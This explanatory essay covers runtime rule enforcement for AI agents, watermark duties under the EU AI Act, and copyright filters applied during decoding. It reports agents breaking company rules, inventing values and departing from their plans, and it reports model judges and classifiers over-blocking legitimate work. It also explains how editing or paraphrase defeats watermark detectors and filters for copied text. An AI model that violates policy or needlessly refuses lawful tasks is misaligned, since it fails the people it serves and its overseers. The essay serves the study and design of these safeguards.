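Many rules depend on what the agent has already done. LeanGuard can express three such conditions: that something was true at the previous event, that it happened at least once before, or that it has remained true since a particular event. For example, the shop's agent must read an order's status before changing the order.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write each rule as a formula about the whole sequence of calls. One of their airline rules requires the amount of a refund to come from the reservation:

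∀ refund c, ∃ lookup c′: c′.result ⇝ c.amount ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation

Every refund amount must come from a lookup of the same reservation. An agent that invents the amount breaks this rule even if the amount happens to be right. The debts that Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated from averaged income were unlawful for a similar reason.

A program that can only refuse tool calls cannot make an agent take a required action later, such as reading a file back after writing it, which one of the paper's tests requires. Soteria therefore has the agent write a plan before it acts, and an automated verifier checks every path through the plan. If a plan for cancelling a booking leaves out the required check on whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip, the verifier rejects it before the agent has called any tool, and the model revises it. Because agents sometimes depart from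 their plans, Soteria also checks each call as the agent makes it, and at the end it checks whether the agent has left any required action undone.

Laws often require people to act later, such as the lender's duty to supply its reasons within 30 days of a request. An agent may finish its task in minutes, so something else would have to track the deadline.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) generate rules in Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon. Cedar keeps no memory between decisions, so rules about the order of actions are difficult to enforce. Mondl and colleagues plan to address this in future work.

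Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe permitted sequences with regular expressions, a notation for patterns. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. In simplified form, Sapien's policy might be

```
list_transactions . send_money(to and amount match a payment
                               from last week's list)
```

where the dot means "followed by". The agent cannot send money until it has read the list, and it can then send only an amount that appears there, to the person who paid it. A language model writes a new policy of this kind for each request. Sapien therefore checks that the agent is doing what the user asked, but not whether a company's rules or the law permit it.

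### Conditions that need a judge

When a user asks for a summary of some notes by email, code can check the recipient's address but not whether the summary is faithful to the notes. Sapien's policy can therefore include a yes-or-no question for a language model, which sees only the notes and the email. The agent's call to send the email must also satisfy all the coded conditions, so a mistaken "yes" cannot send it to anyone else. A mistaken "no" can still block legitimate work. In one test, the language model blocked an update to a user's "standing order" for rent because the system had stored it as a one-time payment. Across four models, agents completed one to five fewer of 97 short tasks with Sapien than without it.

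A language model could instead judge every call using the whole conversation. Yu and colleagues built a judge like this for the airline test. Agents completed about as many tasks as with NOMOS, but conversations took 74% longer. Such judges also make factual mistakes. When Yu and colleagues used a model to audit their hand-written rules, its verdicts differed from theirs on 77 calls, and in 30 of those it got plain facts wrong. For instance, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as having missed a 24-hour cancellation deadline. Code is clearly better for checking conditions like time limits.

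Another option is to translate the vague condition into strict code anyway. Bhat and colleagues did this with a safety test's warning against "calling tools before obtaining the necessary information". Their checks were cautious, and agents became less helpful on tasks they could have completed safely.

### Comparing the six systems

| System | Source of the rules | What decides on a call | Main result |
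|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar policies | Agent's instructions, tool descriptions, policy documents | Cedar rules | Would have blocked 167 of 300 recorded runs that already had hand-coded safeguards |
| interwhen | Company policy, past runs, user's request | Generated code, in one version with Lean proofs | Phone-company score rose from 32% to 42% with policy checks alone, and to 88% with all checks |
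| NOMOS | Company policy | Fixed rules | Airline violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of changes |
| Sapien | User's request | Permitted sequences and a narrow model judge | Agents completed 43 of 80 long tasks, against 45 without a policy |
| LeanGuard | Company policy | Lean rules | Forbidden calls fell from at least 33 to none |
| Soteria | Company policy, tool descriptions | Verified plan and a check on each call | No violations in 207 tasks with any of four models |

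These results can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests used different agents, rules and measures. Soteria and LeanGuard each had zero violations, measured against their own formal rules. While auditing Soteria's results, He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones, so its zero applies to the final version. NOMOS may look worse partly because its designers measured it against rules that it did not enforce.

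Soteria's gains in useful work are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, agents using Soteria completed 90.4% of the shop's tasks without a violation, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative. On longer computing tasks, the same model completed 18.6% with Soteria and 30.2% with no safeguards, although most of the completions without safeguards involved violations. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80.

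Most of interwhen's improvement came from checks that its designers added after studying past runs, or that a small model derived from the user's request. In one case, the policy let the agent add "at most" 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the test's answer key required exactly 2 GB. A check for exactly 2 GB raises the score but blocks smaller amounts that the policy allows.

The Cedar result is the hardest to interpret. Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of agents working with medical records against a synthetic policy of 88 rules. The Cedar version covers more of those rules than the 23 that earlier researchers had coded by hand. It blocked 85 of the 86 safeguarded runs in which the agent tried to change a record, but a program that refused every change would have scored slightly higher. The experiment did not measure whether agents could still do their work.

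### Company policies and statutes

Most of these tests use a company's own policy, which is easier to encode than a statute. Its terms tend to match fields in the company's database, such as "delivered" or "pending". The company can also rewrite an unclear sentence in its policy, which it can't do with a statute. For a separate banking test, Yu and colleagues wrote their own policy and replaced its confirmation clause after finding that it blocked legitimate tasks.

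An agent can also break the law while following the policy. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, when a customer withdraws from an online purchase, the seller must refund them by the original means of payment, unless they expressly agree to another and pay no fee for it. The shop's rule on refund destinations would let an agent choose a gift card without asking. The separate rule on confirmation probably prevents this, but only if answering "yes" to a list of details counts as express agreement, which a court would have to decide. If the policy also refused a return that the directive guarantees, the checks would enforce that violation every time.

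In September 2026, the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, announced a project in *Machine-readable governance* that comes closer to testing legal rules. It will examine whether code can enforce rules such as purpose limitation when agents use company data. Purpose limitation restricts what an organisation may do with data it collected for a particular purpose. The institute has not published results yet.

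### Training agents to follow the law

Developers can also train the model itself to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. They observe that legal scholars used to imagine hard-coding a few legal constraints because computers could not interpret ordinary legal language. Current models can read statutes directly, so nobody would need to translate the law into code first. A model trained this way could also apply a word like "reasonable" to a situation no programmer had foreseen.

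OpenAI has also moved towards judgment in its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and drops many detailed instructions about style. OpenAI says more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The models must still stay within firm boundaries and accept human oversight. This approach differs from law-following AI when a user wants something illegal. Faithfulness to the user would favour doing it, so any refusal has to come from the other values or the boundaries.

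As with chatbot disclosures, training does not rule out violations. In He and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards broke at least one rule in 18% of airline tasks and 12% of shop tasks, even though its instructions included the full policy. Newer models may well do better.

Formal rules and trained judgment can each catch errors the other misses. The rules would stop a refund to the wrong card even if the agent had forgotten the policy, and a careful agent might decline that refund even if the rule was missing, as it was in NOMOS. The agent's ability also affects how many tasks it completes within the rules. Under Soteria's airline rules, GPT-5.4-mini completed 60% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88%.

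If an agent attempts something forbidden in 5% of tasks and the rules catch 90% of those attempts, violations occur in 0.5% of tasks. The rate could be higher if the agent's own model, or a similar one, drafted the rules, because the rules might then contain the same misreading of the policy that led to the forbidden attempt.

However, combining the agent with rules leads to more wrongful refusals, because either can block a lawful action. A passenger who wants only a cabin upgrade still can't get it if the program refuses the agent's call, even if the agent understands the policy. The agent would need a way to pass the case to an employee authorized to override the rule.

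## Marks that the law requires in AI-generated content

Regulation B specifies only what a lender's letter must contain, while Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build a technical property into the output itself. A company that provides a system for generating audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The company's methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" to the extent that this is "technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

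The duty to mark AI-generated content took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until December 2, so the duty now covers those too. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that violates the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is lower for small firms. The guidelines also say that providers must make a detector available as well as marking the content.

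The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2026) contains more specific instructions for companies that choose to sign it. The European Commission judged this final version of the Code adequate on July 8, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

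### Which outputs need a mark

The Act does not require a provider to mark output when the system only assists with standard editing, when it does not "substantially alter" the user's input or its meaning, or when the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The guidelines also exclude source code, single words, image captions and messages that only machines read.

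The second exception depends on a vague word, which the guidelines explain mostly through examples:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting a text's grammar | Summarising the text |
| Translating it | Rewriting it so that its style, structure and meaning change |
| Blurring a face in a photo | Replacing the face |
| Lightening the photo | Lightening it so much that its message changes |

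The first three rows are fairly easy to encode, because the program usually knows whether the user asked for a translation or a summary. (The exemption for translation is generous, since the model chooses every word and may get the meaning wrong.) The last row is harder, because the program would have to understand what the photo conveys to decide whether the exemption applies. Darkening a holiday photo might change nothing important, but using the same brightness control on a news photo could make a peaceful street look threatening.

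A provider could avoid the question by marking all its AI system's output. That would satisfy Article 50(2), but a check might then give the same result for a letter with AI-corrected spelling as for one written entirely by AI. The Code encourages providers to record the type of edit in a file's metadata, which would help people tell the two apart.

### A signed record attached to a file

One way to mark an image is to attach a signed record of where it came from. In the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, this works roughly as follows:

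1. The program computes a hash of the image, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the image.
2. It writes a record that contains the hash and statements such as "generated by AI", the name of the system and the time.
3. It signs the record with the provider's private key and attaches it to the file.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record.

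If both checks succeed, the viewer knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the image since. But the record is separate from the pixels, and a website that resizes an uploaded picture may produce a new file without the record. The Code therefore requires a second layer, an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs.

IPTC, a standards body for the news media, interprets the Code's passage on provenance standards as referring to C2PA and a related format, though the Code does not prescribe C2PA by name. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) states that Google supports C2PA and has its own watermarking technology, SynthID. The Code requires only a watermark for plain text in a chat window, because there is nowhere to attach a provenance record.

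### A watermark in the choice of words

A text watermark acts at the same point as constrained decoding, but it shifts the probabilities of tokens instead of ruling some out. In a well-known version from 2023, the program does three things before each token:

1. It combines a secret key with the preceding token to select half of the vocabulary.
2. It raises the probabilities of the tokens in that half and rescales all of them to add up to one.
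3. It picks a token at random as usual.

The favoured half changes from token to token, so no word becomes noticeably common. Suppose the favoured tokens have a combined probability of 50% at each step, and the program multiplies their probabilities by 7/3 before rescaling. Their share rises to 70%, and a text of 200 tokens will contain about 140 favoured ones.

Anyone with the key can work out which half was favoured at each step and count. In a text without the watermark, each token has a 50% chance of being in the favoured half. The expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7. The detector measures how far the actual count is above 100 in standard deviations:

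z = (140 − 100) / √50 ≈ 5.7

Roughly one in 100 million unmarked texts would score this high. The calculation assumes the tokens are independent, so a detector should count a repeated phrase only once.

The detector needs a threshold. If it flags texts with a z of at least 4, it will wrongly flag about three in 100,000 unmarked texts. How many marked texts it catches depends on their length:

| Tokens | Favoured tokens expected | Typical z | Share of marked texts caught |
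|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 2.8 | 8% |
| 100 | 70 | 4.0 | 55% |
| 200 | 140 | 5.7 | 96% |
| 800 | 560 | 11.3 | Nearly all |

This is why the Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens. Bontcheva and colleagues expect the limit to fall as methods improve.

Predictable text also carries little signal. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 99%. The same adjustment then raises the chance of a favoured token only from 1% to 2.3% if "Paris" is in the unfavoured half, and from 99% to 99.6% if it is in the favoured half. On average, the program picks a favoured token 50.9% of the time instead of 70%. Two hundred tokens this predictable would contain about 102 favoured ones, for a z of 0.3, which is typical of unmarked text. Where only one token is possible, as in most of a credit denial letter, the watermark has no effect.

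Editing weakens the signal too. If someone revises a 200-token text until half of its tokens no longer carry the mark, the expected count falls to 120 and z to 2.8. An 800-token text edited to the same extent would still have a z of 5.7.

So even a program that always applies the watermark can't guarantee that each output is detectable. A provider could run the detector on each finished reply and generate another if the signal was too weak, which is rejection sampling again. But if the user asked for a list of EU capitals, every correct reply might fail the detector's test.

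### SynthID-Text's tournament

Favouring half of the vocabulary distorts the model's choices, although less drastically than masking does. SynthID-Text, which Google has used on text from its Gemini models, largely avoids this by choosing each token in a tournament. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in each round. The program then:

1. draws candidates at random using the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times;
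2. pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher score in each pair, choosing at random if they tie;
3. repeats this with the winners and the next round's scores until one candidate is left.

Suppose the model is completing "The meeting was" and the tournament has two rounds:

| Word | Model's probability | Score in round 1 | Probability after round 1 | Score in round 2 | Final probability |
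|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 40% | 0 | 20% | 1 | 30% |
| short | 30% | 1 | 45% | 0 | 22.5% |
| useful | 20% | 1 | 30% | 1 | 45% |
| dull | 10% | 0 | 5% | 0 | 2.5% |

Each round changes a word's probability from p to

p × (1 + g − q)

where g is the word's score and q is the total probability of all the words that score 1. In this example q is 0.5 in both rounds, so a score of 1 multiplies a word's probability by 1.5 and a score of 0 halves it.

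The probability of "useful" has more than doubled here, but with a different key or different preceding words, the scores might raise the probability of "dull" instead. Since scores of 0 and 1 are equally likely, g and q both average one half, and the multiplier averages one. Across many keys, each word's average probability therefore equals the one the model gave it. The published system uses 30 rounds. Actually running the tournament would require more than a billion candidates per token, so the program calculates the final probabilities with the formula.

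To detect the watermark, a program recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. The average is close to 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Like the simpler method, this works poorly on short or predictable passages. In a predictable passage, every candidate in a tournament may be the same word, such as "Paris", so the tournament can't favor a higher-scoring token.

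Google DeepMind reported a live test of the system in *Nature* in 2024, covering nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without. The shares of responses that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down differed between the two groups by hundredths of a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the watermark did not noticeably reduce quality, at least for users who rate responses. The live test did not measure how often a detector could still find the watermark after people had copied and edited the text.

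### Turning "robust" and "effective" into thresholds

The guidelines define the Act's adjectives, and the Code turns them into steps a company can carry out. Some steps have clear thresholds, but others are worded as vaguely as the Act.

| Term in the Act | Meaning in the guidelines | What the Code requires | What a regulator still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | The solution detects its marks and lets people tell the system's output from other content | A detector with results people can understand | Whether people do understand them |
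| Reliable | Detection is accurate under normal conditions | Tests that show "low error rates" | How low is low enough |
| Robust | Detection stays accurate after common changes and attacks | Tests against both | How much change a mark must survive |
| Interoperable | Detection works across different companies' systems | A shared way to find or use detectors by February 2, 2027 | Whether the company's method is good enough |
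| Technically feasible | Current technology can do it | Two layers for most files, one for plain text, none for text under 200 tokens | When a new method has become established |

The Code states that there is no quantitative metric for effectiveness. For reliability, it requires companies to measure error rates but sets no maximum. In the 200-token example, a company could lower its threshold from a z of 4 to 2. The detector would then catch almost every marked text but also flag about 2% of unmarked ones. If a university checked 1,000 essays that students had written themselves, it would wrongly suspect about 20 of them. With a threshold of 4, it would probably suspect none, but the detector would miss about 4% of marked texts. A company could argue that its error rates were low with either threshold.

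The European Commission says that feasibility does not depend on an individual company's resources, and that nobody has to use a method that is still experimental. But the Act also lets companies consider costs, so a regulator has to decide when a better watermark is too expensive for what it adds. These decisions will change over time, because companies have to update their methods as the state of the art develops.

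Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their systems against their own benchmarks. During the drafting of the Code, the human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) asked for public summaries of the results. The final Code requires signatories to give regulators documentation on request, but does not require them to publish their results. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to compare different companies' claims that their systems are "robust".

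Signing the Code makes a company's legal position safer. Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may take this into account when they set fines. Companies that do not sign have to show that their own methods work, for example by comparing them with the Code's measures. But Bontcheva and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In terms of the two sets from the beginning, the Code describes a C that regulators expect to lie inside L, but a court could disagree.

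### China and California

China's labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, rely more on visible labels. Providers must label generated content that could mislead the public and add the provider's name or code and a reference number to the file's metadata. The rules encourage hidden watermarks but do not require them. An accompanying national standard requires the lettering on an image to be at least 5% as tall as the image's shorter side, and the label on a video to last at least two seconds. A program can check both minimums, unlike a vague requirement such as "conspicuous".

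A user can ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must first explain that the user will be responsible for labelling it, and must keep a log for at least six months. Chinese platforms must also check for the metadata when someone posts a file, and tell viewers if they find it.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start date from January to August 2, 2026, the same day as the EU's. It covers images, video and audio but not text, which is the hardest to mark. Providers must offer a free detector, give users the option of a visible label, and include a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider, the system and its version, the time, and the individual item. The disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as technically feasible.

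| | EU, Article 50(2) | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2, 2026 | September 1, 2025 | August 2, 2026 |
| Text | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Hidden mark | Signed metadata and a watermark for most files, under the Code | Metadata, with a watermark encouraged | A disclosure with prescribed details |
| Visible label | A separate duty, in Article 50(4) | Required for content that could mislead | Optional for the user |

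### Whether a mark prevents deception

Article 50 is meant to reduce deception, manipulation and fraud, but a hidden mark helps only if somebody checks for it. The Act requires providers to tell people clearly that content is AI-generated, no later than their first exposure to it. For hidden marks, the guidelines interpret "first exposure" as the moment when a person opens the detector to verify the content. Someone who believes a fake photograph of a flood has no reason to do that, so they can remain deceived even if the provider has complied fully.

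Readers may not be able to check plain text for a watermark, because the Code lets companies restrict text watermark detectors to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators. The Code allows this because text watermarks can give misleading results. The restriction may prevent false accusations against students, but it is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, which say that detectors must be available to the people who may see the content.

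Article 50(4) requires organisations and professionals who use AI to make deep fakes to disclose this to viewers visibly or audibly, with lighter rules for art and satire. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. If someone makes a fake video of a neighbour and shares it with friends, the provider's hidden mark may be the only sign of where it came from.

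The absence of a mark also proves little. Suppose half of 1,000 images on a website are AI-generated, and a detector finds marks on 80% of those and on none of the others. Of the 600 images without a detectable mark, 100, or one in six, are AI-generated. Viewers who have come to rely on marks might trust these unmarked images more than they did before.

A mark also shows how an image was made, not whether it is accurate. An AI-generated diagram of the heart that carries a mark could be correct, and a genuine photograph, which would carry no mark, could mislead people if its caption named the wrong war. According to the Code, visible labels are not meant to tell people whether content is trustworthy.

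Platforms could read hidden marks automatically and show people a label, as China requires. The AI Act does not require this of platforms that only distribute other people's content, although the European Commission's guidelines encourage them to preserve the marks and make them identifiable. But more labels would not necessarily help. PPC Land reports that Meta warned when it signed the Code that a growing array of labels and disclosures could end up "overwhelming people". Researchers can test whether viewers notice and understand a label, but a detector's success rate in finding the mark does not measure this.

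## Copyright limits applied while a model writes

A song lyric written by a model can infringe the songwriter's copyright even if it carries a perfect watermark. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it protected, and can memorise some passages well enough to reproduce them. To make this impossible, a developer would first have to define what the model must not write, and copyright law does not supply a list of forbidden strings.

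### What a filter would have to encode

In the US, someone who sues for copying generally has to prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the new work is substantially similar to it. Access matters because independent creation is lawful. The Supreme Court has given the example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other and who each hold a copyright.

Copyright law has no numerical test for similarity, and infringement is not limited to word-for-word copying. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes how one federal appeals court combines an objective comparison with the response of a lay observer, while another asks whether the defendant took "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners".

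A word-for-word copy may be lawful because the user has a licence or the copyright has expired. Copyright protects only the way an author expresses an idea, so anyone may reuse the idea itself. Many countries also allow quotation and parody, and US courts apply a broader test of fair use, which weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a magazine had infringed copyright by printing about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir. In 1994 it held that a rap group's commercial parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use, although it copied the song's opening line.

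Substantial similarity and fair use are both standards, and three trained coders encoded even the narrower Australian exceptions very differently. A program with access only to the output also lacks most of the relevant facts. The same stanza could be a quotation in an essay or an unlicensed copy on a lyrics website, depending on what the user does with it.

### The Munich decisions

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced well-known German lyrics. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that simple requests could obtain large parts of the lyrics verbatim. On November 11, 2025, the Munich court granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT's attribution of altered lyrics to the authors violated their personality rights.

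The Munich Regional Court found OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs because the prompts were simple and the model determined the specific content (Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*). It also found a second infringement, treating the lyrics memorised in the model as a reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). The exception for text and data mining covered the copying needed to assemble training data, but not the training. The case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

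The same regional court ruled against the music generator Suno on July 31, 2026, in a case about six songs. GEMA had complained that Suno's versions of songs such as "Mambo No. 5" were barely distinguishable from the originals, as n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reports. The court again found infringement in both the model and its outputs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a compressed file such as an MP3 and spent 30 pages on US fair use, because some of the copying took place in the US. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno owes damages.

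Other courts may not follow the Munich court. In November 2025 the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper say US courts have not yet decided this question. They expect those courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. In 2025, judges in New York let plaintiffs proceed with claims that some of OpenAI's outputs were substantially similar to their works. A California judge had earlier rejected the theory that every output infringes.

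If the Munich court is right, a filter on outputs can prevent only part of the infringement. Even if the filter kept a model from ever writing out a lyric, the model would still contain the lyric, and storing the model in Germany would still be unlawful.

### Blocking listed sequences

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, designed an early filter called MemFree. It works as follows:

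1. Before the model is used, a program lists sequences of n tokens from the training data. In the main experiments n was 10, and the list covered sequences that occurred at least ten times.
2. When the model proposes a token, the program joins it to the previous nine.
3. If the resulting sequence is on the list, the program masks that token and the model picks another.

The list is stored in a Bloom filter, a compact table that matches every listed sequence but occasionally matches an unlisted one too. For a dataset of about 800 GB, a filter of repeated sequences took up 1.6 GB, and one of all sequences took up 40.5 GB.

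MemFree stopped exact copying of the listed sequences, but the models still produced near-copies. When the filter blocked the next word of a memorised passage, the models sometimes misspelled it, changed the spacing or wrote "&" for "and", and carried on with the original. Changing one token in every ten is enough to pass the filter, so a model could reproduce a 200-token passage with 180 tokens intact.

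Ippolito and colleagues found a similar weakness in GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, which had a filter that blocked outputs matching about 150 characters of public code. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from the video game Quake. But when the researchers translated the prompt's variable names into French, Copilot wrote the function with French names, and the filter did not block it.

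### A quotation the filter blocks and a copy it passes

Suppose a novel opens with "The lighthouse keeper counted the drowned every morning before he made his tea." For simplicity, assume that each word is one token and that the list contains every ten-word sequence in the novel.

A student asks a model for a review that quotes and discusses a novel's opening. The program blocks the tenth word, "he", because it completes a listed sequence. The model might write "before making his tea" instead, which would misquote the novel.

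Another user asks for the first chapter. The model lightly rewords the original, writing "Each morning the lighthouse keeper counted the drowned, and then he made his tea" and changing every later sentence just as little.

| Output | Longest copied run | MemFree | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review that quotes one sentence | 13 words | Blocks it | Lawful quotation |
| Whole chapter, lightly reworded | 6 words here | Passes it | Infringement, without permission |

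Reducing n to five would block this rewording, but it could also block common phrases such as "at the end of the day", and the model could still produce a different rewording.

### Later filters and comparative tests

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes a filter that checks a finished response instead of each token. It looks up every run of 25 characters in a Bloom filter and merges overlapping matches, so 76 consecutive matches become one quotation of 100 characters. The method is guaranteed to find every quotation of at least 25 characters from the indexed works. It also detects near-copies made up of several short quotations, but it cannot determine whether a quotation is lawful.

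*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods that act during generation. The researchers gave models excerpts from 16 novels still under US copyright and measured how much the continuations overlapped with the real text. Because any two texts overlap a little by chance, they used a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text as the baseline. The table shows each method's best scores for Llama 3.1 70B while closing at least 75% of the gap in copying between Llama and the safe model. The factual accuracy scores come from a separate test on biographies, and another language model graded fluency.

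| Method | What it does | Supported claims | Fluency, out of 5 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemFree | Blocks listed sequences | 37% | 3.18 | None |
| RCAD | Lowers tokens that a protected passage makes likelier | 37% | 3.38 | 2.0 times |
| CP-Fuse | Balances two models | 20% | 3.21 | 1.3 times |
| TokenSwap | Takes the odds of common words from a small model | 44% | 3.77 | 1.3 times |
| Anchored Decoding | Stays close to the safe model | 53% | 4.02 | 1.1 times |
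| Safe model alone | | 9% | 3.00 | |

Telling the model not to output copyrighted material barely reduced copying and never reached the 75% mark. MemFree reached it for only one of six pairs of models. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MemFree and RCAD, because each had only one retrieved passage to check against.

Less literal copying is harder to prevent. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested three defences on a smaller Llama model trained on five old novels until it had memorised much of them. Without a defence, the model copied 26% of the true continuation on average. Subtracting the predictions of a second model that had also memorised the novels reduced copying only to about 20%. Training the model to prefer refusals reduced it to 0.2%, but 58% of its answers to ordinary factual questions became repetitive or incoherent (10–14% with a Mistral model).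 A classifier that reads the model's internal state before it answers reduced copying to 3%.

The classifier also did best on paraphrase, with only one response in 200 flagged as too close in meaning to the novel, but it did so by refusing 84% of the requests. One of these requests was to describe Jonathan Harker's first encounter with Count Dracula. Even if *Dracula* were still under copyright, a short description of that scene in the model's own words would often be lawful, so the low rate is probably due in part to over-blocking. Alshehyari and colleagues say their similarity threshold is a screening rule, not a legal determination.

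### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, avoid lists of forbidden text. They compare a model with one that never had access to the work in question. For each protected work C, let safe_C be a model trained without C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

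Summing both sides over all outputs substantially similar to C gives the same bound on the chance of writing any of them. Suppose the safe model would produce something similar to a particular song by coincidence once in a trillion attempts (10⁻¹²). If k is 10, the real model can do so at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often, or about once in a billion (10⁻⁹).

The bound holds for any set of outputs, including the reworded chapter that MemFree would allow, so nobody has to define "substantially similar" in code. The bound is useful only if the safe model is very unlikely to produce those outputs.

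### Combining two models

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be impossibly expensive, but Vyas and colleagues show that two models can be enough. They split the training data in half so that each work appears in only one half, and train models q₁ and q₂ on the two halves. The combined model gives each output the lower of its two probabilities, and divides by their sum, Z, so that the results add up to one:

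p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z

Suppose a user asks for a song about the sea. The model trained on the first half of the data has memorised song A, and the model trained on the second half has memorised song B.

| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Lower of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 0.5 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Song B | 10⁻¹² | 0.5 | 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| New song 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
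| New song 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each original model copies a song half the time, but the combined model almost never does. Since q₂ never had access to song A, it is the safe model for that song, and the combined model's probability of producing the song is at most q₂'s probability divided by Z. Here Z is 0.5, so the limit is twice q₂'s probability, and k is 1. The more the two models' probabilities overlap, the larger Z is and the stronger the guarantee. A k of 10 corresponds to a Z of about 0.001, where the models overlap very little.

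Computing Z over all possible texts isn't practical. One alternative is rejection sampling, which discards an ordinary model's output if that model gives it more than 2ᵏ times the probability it gets from either model trained on half the data. Vyas and colleagues tried this on an image generator whose training data contained many copies of two pictures. The method rejected 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images copied either picture.

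Vyas and colleagues also combined small language models one token at a time, and the combination predicted text slightly better than either model alone. For the larger pair, the average k was 0.23 per token, or about 46 over 200 tokens. That limits a passage's probability to 2⁴⁶ (about 70 trillion) times its baseline probability. The limit is still very small for a typical 200-token passage, because text from these models had about 3.2 bits of unpredictability per token. The baseline probability would be around 2⁻⁶⁴⁵, and the bound would be about 2⁻⁵⁹⁹. They call this kind of estimate crude, because real passages differ from the average.

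The method assumes that each work appears in only one half of the data, but popular lyrics appear on many websites, and reviews and fan pages quote them. If song A were in both halves, both models could give it a probability of 0.5, and taking the lower value would not suppress it. Vyas and colleagues can handle a work that appears in m items by splitting the data into m + 1 parts, but a lyric found on 1,000 pages would require 1,001 models.

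Anchored Decoding replaces the two halves with a strong ordinary model and the safe model from He and colleagues' comparison. For each token, the program blends their probabilities:

p(token) ∝ safe(token)ʷ × strong(token)¹⁻ʷ

The program chooses the weight w to keep the blend within a fixed budget of divergence from the safe model. When the two models agree, it saves the unused budget for later. If the strong model assigns the prompt a far higher probability than the safe model does, the strong model has probably memorised the text, so the program starts with a smaller budget. The main version limits the average divergence, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on every output. The total budgets tested for 200 tokens ranged from 20 to 4,000, so the measured reduction in copying is better evidence than the proof alone.

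### What the bound leaves out

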